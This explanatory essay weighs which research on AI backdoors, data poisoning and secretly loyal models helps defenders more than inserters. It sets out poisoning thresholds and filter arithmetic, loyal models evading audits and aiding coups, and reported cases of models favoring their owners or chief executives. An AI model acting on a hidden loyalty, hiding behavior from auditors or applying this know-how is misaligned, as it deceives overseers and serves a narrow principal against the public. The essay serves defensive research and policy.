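# Which research on AI backdoors and hidden objectives favors defenders, and how to prioritize it

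## What are backdoors, hidden objectives and secret loyalties?

A backdoor is behavior that someone has built into an AI model and that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, appears. A hidden objective is a goal that a model has learned in training to pursue and does not disclose. It is a secret loyalty if someone installed it to advance a specific actor's interests. That actor, the principal, can be a person, a company, a government, or an office such as a presidency. An inserter is anyone who tries to put a backdoor or hidden objective into a model. A defender is anyone, inside or outside the company that made the model, who tries to prevent, find or remove one.

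The terms overlap. For example, a model that starts working for its principal only after it reads a password has both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. "Loyalty" does not imply that the model feels anything. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model by its outputs and actions, which advance the principal's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. A loyalty can also be overt, as when a developer's published rules tell a model to favor the developer. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defenses.

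### How training works, and where an inserter could interfere

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers learned in training that no engineer sets by hand. Hidden behavior is possible because a model learns patterns from data, whereas developers write ordinary software as instructions that a reviewer can read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that tampered data can bias a model without leaving obvious traces in the finished system.

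Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, usually the stage that needs the most computing power, the model learns general patterns from this text. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, often with feedback from thousands of contracted workers, according to the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The developer then releases the model, monitors its performance and keeps updating it. The stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so a company that releases a model may never have controlled the data or weights it started from.

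An inserter has different opportunities at each stage. Pretraining draws on public sources, so an outsider can attempt data poisoning (changing the training data to make the resulting model behave as the inserter wants) without entering the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this by placing text in public code repositories, and that the model DeepSeek R1, trained on that text, acquired a weakness that let users get around its safety rules. The method is imprecise because an outsider cannot know whether the text will pass the developer's filters, or have the intended effect if it does.

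Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so an inserter generally needs insider access. That access also lets the inserter see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than public data. Some of it comes from users, which gives outsiders a more limited way to tamper with it.

An inserter might also tamper with the weights directly. Crude edits tend to be noticed, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that an inserter could replace the legitimate weights with a version trained elsewhere. Updates after release give an inserter another chance to use any of these methods.

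### Fixed triggers and open-ended goals

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions, which the research organization Forethought describes in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, its summary of their paper. Activation breadth is about when the model acts, and ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger that the inserter defined to continually assessing whether the situation calls for action. Action breadth is about what the model does, and ranges from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful to the principal.

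Suppose a hospital uses a model to compare bids from suppliers, one of them an invented firm called Ostrel. At the narrow end of both dimensions, the model recommends Ostrel in the same words whenever a bid carries a particular reference number, and it compares all other bids fairly. At the broad end, the model works for Ostrel's owner in everything it does. It might shorten the account of an Ostrel product recall in one report, propose a deadline that suits the firm in another, then stop favoring Ostrel for weeks because an auditor is reading its output. The inserter specified none of these acts. Mixed cases exist too, such as a password that makes the model serve the principal in open-ended ways. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models near the narrow end that escaped tests limited to inputs and outputs.

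With a standard backdoor, the inserter decides during training when the model will misbehave and what it will do, and the model carries out that learned association. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon describes a broad secret loyalty as one where the inserter gives the model a goal and the model works out how to pursue it. This requires abilities that a simple backdoor doesn't. The model needs some internal representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and it must recognize an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and pick an act that fits the circumstances.

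This difference changes what a defender looks for. Some methods for finding backdoors search for a shortcut, a small change to the input that reliably produces one output. A loyalty that depends on the model's judgment may leave no such shortcut. But there are far fewer plausible principals than possible triggers, so a defender can sensibly ask whether a model favors a given government or its own developer. Answering that is harder than checking a suspected trigger, which only requires running the input and looking at the output. Establishing favoritism requires tests across many situations and a way to distinguish consistent bias from noise. Kwon concedes that the short list of principals helps less when the loyalty stays inactive until the model receives a password.

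Banerjee and Aarne define secret loyalties more narrowly than Kwon and colleagues do. They put systematic political bias at the mild end of a scale, since evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions, followed by basic backdoors and then "sophisticated" secret loyalties. They think the same tampering may produce either of the last two, depending on how capable the model is. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues by planning and concealment. They also reserve the term for models that need no trigger, and they judged that the models available when they wrote could not yet scheme in this way. Kwon and colleagues also count narrow loyalties, so they can treat secret loyalties as something researchers have already built.

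### Who could insert one

Banerjee and Aarne profile the actors who might tamper with a model. The table mostly follows their profiles but separates executives from other employees.

| Inserter | Access | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data poisoner, such as a lone individual or a terrorist group | Public sources that developers collect for pretraining | No control over filtering or over the final effect |
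| State agency | Public data, network intrusion, recruited employees, compromised suppliers | Diplomatic cost and retaliation after exposure |
| Employee | Legitimate access to data, training code or weights; knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Prosecution; the limits of one person's access and skills |
| Executive | Authority to override security controls, to justify unusual access and to influence internal reviews | Needs staff, or capable AI systems, to do the technical work |
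| Misaligned AI, a system whose goals depart from what its developer intended | Whatever access it receives for coding or AI research | Its own abilities and the developer's monitoring |

An attack can involve more than one kind of attacker. A state may recruit an engineer, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* allows for attacks that combine outsiders, insiders and misaligned systems. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, given their budgets and their record of operations against nuclear programs and industrial control systems. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals, who would earn more from ransomware or stealing weights.

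*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models that conceal their aims, argues that penalties can deter people from inserting secret loyalties because they have careers and reputations to lose, whereas defenders cannot deter a training process that produces flaws by accident. However, people can also study the defenders' methods and adapt to them, which a training process cannot do.

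### Why secret loyalties bear on seizures of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) instead ranks leaders of AI companies as the most dangerous inserters, ahead of foreign adversaries, because it addresses the narrower question of who could use AI to take over a state.

Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out a coup and officials to keep the government running. Their refusal has been a check on power, and AI systems that replace them could remove it. If such systems openly obeyed one person, legislators, courts and military officers could object before the systems were deployed. A secretly loyal system could pass its security tests, enter service while appearing lawful, and act for its principal later. It would not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when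 they could keep other forces from intervening.

The emphasis is on company leaders because, once AI systems do most of the work of developing new AI systems, an executive could direct them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. This might happen inside a company years before a military bought anything, and the model would already be prepared to pass an audit at the time of purchase. Fewer human researchers would be there to notice. In his later paper on data poisoning, Davidson puts the threshold for catastrophe at the point where AI systems match human experts at AI research and development.

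Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that the risk depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and that secret loyalties matter for a coup only if governments and militaries deploy such systems in important roles. They also thought it would be very hard, at the time, to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the leading company, or too little access to its models and training data, and so miss a loyalty that better-placed auditors could find. They don't assume that insertion will outpace detection in general. The balance therefore depends partly on the tools and access auditors have, and this is the part of the argument that research and access rules can influence.

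To benefit, an inserter must also give the model one particular goal and be confident that the model has adopted it, which is hard. If the attempt fails, the inserter may hand power to a system with some other hidden aim, and then both inserter and defender lose. The essay on intentional loyalties takes this objection seriously but doubts that it would stop everyone, since some people might accept a high chance of disaster for a small chance of a loyal superintelligence.

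### Grok 4: favoritism without a known inserter

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this behavior on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict, and its visible reasoning included the idea that his stance could provide context. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for an uncontroversial question about the best type of mango.

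The behavior was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and gave the opposite answer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and produced a long comparison. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so searched for his views when asked for its own opinion. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

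xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Fortune (2025) quoted. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but it also knew that it was xAI's model, and so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt to require independent analysis.

The case does not show that anyone deliberately inserted a loyalty. The searches appeared in plain view, which would be odd if someone had meant to hide one, and Willison had reached the innocent explanation four days before xAI offered it. But outsiders could not confirm that explanation. One engineer told the Associated Press, in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, that the behavior seemed "baked into the core of Grok" and that he did not see how it had come about.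 At that point xAI had not published a system card, the technical account that usually accompanies a new model.

Grok may not be the only model to show favoritism that nobody installed. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from different laboratories in simulated organizations and found signs that they favored the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being instructed to. The essay on intentional loyalties separates where a motivation came from (someone who inserted it or an accident of training) from what it is (loyalty to someone or some other goal), and names Grok as a possible case of accidental loyalty. Accidental loyalties make a defender's work harder because, if models often come to favor their makers, an installed loyalty looks less suspicious and a defender who finds one learns little about who is responsible.

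### One finding, two readers

Defenders need to know how secret loyalties arise and which tests reveal them, both to find them and to tell installed ones from accidental ones. An inserter can use the same knowledge. If a researcher shows that a certain test exposes models with a secret loyalty to their developer, a company can run the test before each release, but an inserter who has read the result can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Similarly, if a researcher shows that some hidden behavior survives further training, defenders learn not to rely on that training, and inserters learn that the attempt is worth making. The research agenda of Kwon and colleagues includes both building secretly loyal models and testing defenses against them.

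## How can one tell which side a piece of research helps?

Defenders and inserters usually both learn of a result about hidden behavior, so a result can be useful to defenders without favoring them. A result is defense-favoring if it lowers the expected harm from inserters once both sides have it and have adapted to it. Calling a result defense-favoring is therefore a forecast that nobody can check on the day of publication. Writers on technology policy, scientific publishing and military strategy have developed ways to make such forecasts less arbitrary.

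### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But they can influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and diagnostics and to delay biological weapons. He regarded work that advances offense and defense equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead.

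Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. Their model case is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the harm from others. Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories, which carry over to hidden behavior fairly well:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. A more reliable way to insert a backdoor would be one.
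- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as a training system that rejects unapproved changes would.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the danger from it, as an audit of a finished model does.
- Substitute technologies bring similar benefits at less risk. A developer might train on a smaller dataset of known origin instead of text from the open web.

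The approach only works if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. They offer the approach as one way to generate policy options, which then need broader examination. Vitalik Buterin's later variant, "def/acc", puts more weight on accelerating defense than on slowing offense, according to *Beyond Defensive Technology*.

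Foresight is the harder requirement for research on hidden behavior because one paper can fall into two categories. The description of a new detector is a defensive technology, but someone inserting hidden behavior can also learn from it what to evade. Sorting papers by their stated purpose would therefore misclassify many of them.

### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this problem for AI research in general in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics argued, as people often do in computer security, that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy was poor protection. Two master's students at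 Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often work for software flaws, but they attribute this to features of software that other fields may lack. In their framework, they first ask what attackers would know without the publication. Attackers who could discover the result themselves, or get it from one another, gain little from its publication. They then ask whether attackers could use the result, since some findings contain everything an attacker needs and others require a large investment or more expertise. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

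Different parts of a publication help different people. A scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could reconstruct it from the paper. Trained weights help those who cannot afford the computing power to train a model themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe again ask whether defenders would have gained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and what it costs to distribute. These factors favor defenders in software. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings that allowed someone with an ordinary key to work out the master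 key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Research on uranium enrichment helps defenders even less, since knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone design a better bunker.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They base this largely on the observation that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that no one can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

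Backdoors fit that argument only partly. A backdoor is a weakness in a model and the process that trained it, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, much as it could fix a flaw in a website. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is fundamental to the system, and this one is, because these models work by learning from data. And once people have downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall those copies. Applying either their pessimism about AI or the optimism of computer security to backdoors therefore requires further argument.

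Two of their recommendations affect how to apply any such test. First, they reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Second, they advise judging a strand of research together with the methods likely to grow out of it, because a single paper's weaknesses may not last. For example, one objection to holding back GPT-2 was that its text was hard to steer toward a chosen topic, but later models had already begun to solve that problem. Similarly, a clumsy method of inserting a hidden objective may deserve more caution than its current performance suggests.

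### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The analysis so far considers one publication at a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into a conflict. This matters here because offensive and defensive research can grow at the same time, particularly if AI systems take over much of the work.

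One of their models concerns undiscovered software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker has enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. Each side finds flaws at random, and the attacker can exploit only those that the defender has missed. For effort up to N on either side, the attacker can then expect

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With ten flaws and enough effort for each side to find two, the attacker ends up with 1.6. If both sides have enough effort to find five, the figure rises to 2.5. At eight it falls back to 1.6, and at ten it reaches zero. Equal growth helps the attacker first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate on gaps in a thin line but not in a line that is strong everywhere.

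They name four conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern. Fully defending any one point must stop an attack there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. Finally, the attack must achieve something if it gets through at any point, and fail if it gets through at none. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with each other. So if both sides double their missiles, the expected number of hits doubles too.

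Whether defenders against hidden behavior can cover every possibility depends on what they are trying to cover. Possible triggers are practically unlimited, so investing more in input testing may never give defenders the advantage. Far fewer people and systems can alter a training run, and a company could conceivably put a control on each. The list of principals a model might plausibly be secretly loyal to is also short, but it is doubtful that checking each one would be enough, since an auditor can suspect the right principal and still miss the loyalty.

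The software model is also too favorable to defenders because a hacker looks for flaws that already exist, whereas an inserter creates one and can place it where defenders are not looking. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, but an inserter who reads the detection literature will try to plant flaws that defenders will not discover. Their general model also treats a conflict as a single round, so it cannot represent each side responding to the other. They suspect that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not examined this in depth.

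### Five questions about a result

These arguments, together with what is particular to secret loyalties, suggest five questions to ask about any research result:

1. Who has the access needed to use it?
2. Does it still work once the inserter knows it?
3. Who moves last?
4. How long does adoption take?
5. Does it serve defenders who are independent of the developer's leaders?

Access limits who can use a finding, even a published one. According to *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on threats and countermeasures, outsiders who poison pretraining data could probably install only a basic backdoor. Many people may therefore be able to use a finding about pretraining data, but with limited control, while fewer, better-placed people may be able to use one about fine-tuning. Defenders also need access. A hospital that can only send a model questions cannot use a detector that reads the model's weights.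 The most promising results for defense rely on something that defenders have and inserters lack, such as a complete record of a training run.

According to the essay, the most dangerous route is for malicious actors to have capable AI agents research new backdoor methods for them. If such agents also supplied the expertise that an inserter lacks, they would widen the Goldilocks zone, and access would be the main remaining barrier. A paper that only specialists can use today might then later help many others.

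Some defenses lose much of their value when inserters learn about them, because people can use the design of a detection system to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability. They cite Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to generate fake news and to help detect it. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles in advance, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. By contrast, a rule that two people must approve every change to the training code still works when everybody knows it, because an inserter who knows the rule still needs the second approval. Even when inserters can adapt to a test, it reduces harm if they can evade it only by making the hidden behavior rarer or weaker.

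Whoever controls the timing often has the advantage of moving last. Before release, an inserter who can keep adjusting a model against a published detector moves last. After release, the defender can move last, because the weights of that version are fixed and a defender who keeps a copy can examine it years later with methods the inserter could not have anticipated. This helps only if the harm has not already happened, and each update gives an inserter another chance to change the model. Someone who plants text on the internet has to act before the developer collects it, and the developer can then choose new filters after collecting it.

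Defenders may take longer than inserters to put research into use. An inserter may only need to read a paper and run some experiments. A defender may have to persuade a company to change its training process, pay for the computing power and investigate false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detector for artificial voices, which might require surveillance of telephone calls and flag ordinary conversations by mistake. A detector with such problems may go unused even if it works in principle. Training data is particularly difficult to protect, because a system that records where data came from can do little for data that a developer collected years earlier without such records.

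Detection needs to be independent of the developer because the developer may be the one inserting the backdoor or hidden objective. In the cases that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, a large technology company such as Facebook is a natural defender, with the money and staff to find solutions itself. Executives who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would have the same resources, and would also control who sees the test results. A detection method that only the company can run would let them test how well they had hidden the loyalty. The method helps others only if an outside auditor, a regulator or a customer can run it, or at least verify that the company ran it honestly.

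Outside access may still not be enough if the defender's tools come from the same place as the model. Forethought's summary of the research agenda on secret loyalties warns that someone with access to the training process could compromise the system that monitors the model. It cites Bowers and colleagues (2026), who showed that a small amount of poisoned data can put a backdoor in a safety classifier (a model that screens for dangerous content) with side effects too slight for adversarial testing to detect.

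### A simple model of harm

The answers can point in different directions, and a small calculation helps to weigh them. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt at insertion succeeds, and *d* the chance that defenders catch the result before it does harm. If the number of attempts and the damage from each undetected success stay the same, expected harm is proportional to

*a*(1 − *d*).

Write *a′* and *d′* for the same two chances after publication, once both sides have adapted. Publication lowers harm if

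*a′*(1 − *d′*) < *a*(1 − *d*).

The following numbers are invented. Suppose insertion currently succeeds in 40 percent of attempts and defenders catch half of the successes. A paper on hidden objectives then raises the success rate to 50 percent but also shows defenders what to look for.

| Invented case | Chance of insertion | Chance of being caught | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
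| After, with slightly better detection | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| After, with much better detection | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.175 |

Defenders detect more after publication in both cases, but in one of them the paper has done harm. The break-even point is a detection rate of 0.60. A researcher therefore has to show that a paper improves detection by enough to outweigh any help it gives attackers with insertion.

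Proportions matter more than percentage points in this comparison. Insertion has become a quarter more likely to succeed, so to compensate, defenders must cut the share of successful insertions they miss by a fifth. That means raising the detection rate from 0.50 to 0.60, or from 0.90 to 0.92, although gains may be harder to achieve at the higher level. The formula can also be used to compare prevention with detection. In the starting case, either halving the chance of insertion to 0.20 or raising detection to 0.75 would cut expected harm to 0.10.

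Delay can make a beneficial result harmful for some time. Suppose the detection rate does reach 0.65, but only after a year, while inserters benefit at once. During that year expected harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 0.05 more than without publication. Each later year saves 0.025, so the paper does no net good until after the third year. If inserters find a way around the method at the end of the second year and detection falls back to 0.60, the savings stop when only half the loss has been recovered. If defenders had received the result a year before everyone else and used that time to adopt it, there would have been no initial loss, which is one reason to consider sharing some findings in stages.

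Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *d*. Researchers can measure detection on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw, but an actual inserter may build something different. Lamerton and Roger wrote in 2026 that earlier work had neither built model organisms of secret loyalties nor systematically tested auditing methods against attacks that favor a particular principal. Detection rates measured on today's models may also be too high for their successors. Banerjee and Aarne expect that models may soon be capable of scheming for an attacker, which they regard as the most severe long-term threat because scheming is hard to detect. The calculation is therefore better for exposing a hidden assumption, such as immediate adoption, than for estimating harm.

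### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes the number of attempts stays constant, but publication may increase it. A paper can give people the idea for an attack or convince them that it would work. In the favorable invented case, where harm per attempt falls from 0.200 to 0.175, just over 14 percent more attempts would cancel the benefit.

Deterrence works in the other direction, since some people may not try if they expect to be caught. In the unfavorable case, where harm per attempt rises to 0.225, a drop in attempts of about 11 percent would offset the increase. People respond to the detection rate they believe in, so a defense can deter them only if they know it exists. This is an argument for publicizing at least the existence of strong defenses, though it is weaker when the attacker is a state that expects to escape punishment.

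A single value of *d* also doesn't show whether defenses fail together. Two audits that each catch half of all compromised models would together catch three quarters if their failures were independent, but only half if both missed the same models. Auditors who use similar methods or learned from the same model organisms could easily miss the same models. If every developer relies on one detector, an inserter who can defeat it can do so at every developer. A new method that performs worse than existing ones may therefore be more useful than a small improvement to the best one, provided that it catches what the others miss.

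The formula treats inserters and defenders as separate people. An executive who controls the audits can be caught only by tests that someone else can run, so a publication that raises the chance of detection for other inserters may leave the executive's near zero. It might even help the executive, who could use the new test to check whether a planned loyalty would be detected. One remedy is to calculate expected harm separately for each kind of inserter, with its own *a*, *d* and potential damage, and add the results. A finding could then reduce the danger from outside data poisoners and still increase total expected harm, if it makes insertion easier for the few people who could use a secretly loyal model to seize power.

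## How much do data records and data filtering help defenders?

Developers can protect training data by recording all of it, so that nobody can add, remove or change a document unnoticed, and by filtering out whatever looks suspicious. A complete record exposes a file that an employee slips into the training set after filtering, because the file has no history. If an outsider plants text on a public website, the record accurately lists that website as the source, so only a filter might keep the text out.

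### What a record of training data contains

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a chain of records that begins when the developer collects a document. For a web page, the developer stores the address and the time of collection. Investigators who learn that someone tampered with a site in a particular week can then find every document collected from it that week. These records don't keep poisoned text out of the data, because a planted text also has a genuine address and date.

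For synthetic data, which is text that an AI model wrote, the developer also records which model wrote each sample. If someone later discovers that a model has a hidden objective, the developer can use these records to find every sample it wrote, but the records don't help anyone discover the objective.

Banerjee and Aarne then want the data stored on write-once drives, where nobody can overwrite or erase a file, with copies in several locations and approval from more than one person for any change. This stops an intruder or employee from altering data after it arrives, but it doesn't fix text that was already poisoned.

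A developer can use hashes to check whether its data has changed. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The developer can calculate hashes when it collects the data, store them separately, and later recalculate them to see if they still match.

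Hashes are most useful when time passes between choosing data and using it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change before a developer downloads it. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a hash taken before any attack completely prevents someone from swapping the content later. Checking hashes also rejects pages that changed for innocent reasons, so the developer loses some good data. Only two of the datasets surveyed came with hashes, and most of the tools people used to download them did not check the hashes.

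A hash cannot show that a file was clean when it was hashed. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) also notes that hashing prevents a developer from misstating which data it used, but that someone still has to check the data for manipulation.

Developers also remove duplicates, filter, rewrite and combine their data, so Banerjee and Aarne want a log of every transformation. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that creates a signed entry for each step, containing the hashes of the entries for its inputs. Users can add entries but not change old ones, because an altered entry would no longer match the hash in the entries that follow. An investigator can trace a finished model back through each step to the original data. The log would expose an attempt to hide a step, but a properly logged step can still use poisoned text.

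Existing tools cover only part of this chain. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that these tools offer either detailed histories that nobody can verify or logs that can't be altered but omit what happened to individual samples. Data from outside suppliers is another gap, because a supplier can hash and sign a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for such data and call for research on how suppliers could prove its integrity.

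It is also hard to prove that a model learned from the recorded data and nothing else. Repeating the whole training run to check is very expensive, and the 2020 paper on training integrity found that its cheaper partial check was vulnerable to certain attacks. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights and the data used at every step, but expect this to need too much storage. Most of that storage would go to the weights. Their example of a large model has 5 trillion weights and learns from 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words). At roughly four bytes per token, the text would fill about 400 terabytes. One copy of the weights, at two bytes each, would take 10 terabytes, so 40 saved copies would need as much space as all the training text.

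### How much poison is enough

Records do little to stop an inserter who works through a source the developer already uses. Whether a filter can stop them depends partly on how much poison they need. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter at every size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

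The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, adding clean data gives little protection. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with up to 100,000 clean samples.

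They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives fine-tuning, and producing gibberish is about as simple as a behavior can be. In a related experiment with another simple behavior, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Later work suggests that 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more harmful backdoor survived clean fine-tuning when poison made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. But in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the earlier experiment, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 percent of test prompts, a far weaker effect. Even a rare success could still be enough for an inserter who gets many attempts.

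An outsider must also get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this process on archived web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated that text an outsider adds to a page on an ordinary website has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. The team's own range is 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automation.

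Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no place for outside text, or because the usual quality checks discard the page. But these checks discarded genuine text almost as often as poison. Once a crawler had captured the text, 5.5 percent of the planted material passed, compared with 7.2 percent of genuine text of the same kind. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training documents. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

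The evidence on whether poison survives fine-tuning is mixed. Graf and colleagues trained small models to prefer one company over another, then fine-tuned them on clean data. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, with larger models more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviors in models of different sizes, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how the largest commercial models would behave.

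A broad secret loyalty may need much more data than any of these. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon reasons that teaching a model a goal it can apply in unfamiliar situations probably takes more examples than teaching it one response to a trigger. If so, a filter has more chances to catch some of the poisoned documents. The documents might also be more conspicuous, since they would have to contain something about the principal, but Kwon is less confident of this than of the need for more data. Models have sometimes acquired surprisingly broad goals from narrow data, which is evidence against both points. Nobody has measured how much data a secret loyalty needs.

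### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that *n* poisoned documents must survive and that a filter catches a share *c* of them. The inserter then has to place, on average,

*n* / (1 − *c*)

documents. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation in tokens, assuming 1,150 per document, while Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680.

| Share of poison caught | Documents to place | Tokens at 1,150 per document | Tokens at 1,680 per document |
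|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 420,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 420 million |

In Banerjee and Aarne's example of 100 trillion training tokens, an inserter facing a filter that catches 99.9 percent of the poison would need to poison only 0.00029 percent of the training data, or 0.00042 percent with the longer documents. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let enough poison through.

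Spot checks are unlikely to find the poison because it makes up such a tiny percentage of the data. If 25,000 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, or one in 400,000, a person who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing even one. But the percentage is a poor guide to the inserter's effort, because it would halve if the developer doubled its clean data, while the number of documents to place would stay the same. Placing 250,000 documents takes far more work than placing 250 and leaves many more traces. If only 0.13 percent of attempts get past ordinary curation, an inserter needs about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and a dedicated filter that caught 99 percent of the poisoned documents that got through would raise that to 19 million. If a loyalty needed 25,000 surviving documents (an invented figure), the same filter would force the inserter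 to get 2.5 million past ordinary curation.

All this assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught. But a filter may catch nearly all poison of a familiar kind and nearly none of an unfamiliar kind. A 99 percent catch rate on known examples is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would catch a new attack, and an inserter who has found a kind of poison the filter misses again needs only 250 documents.

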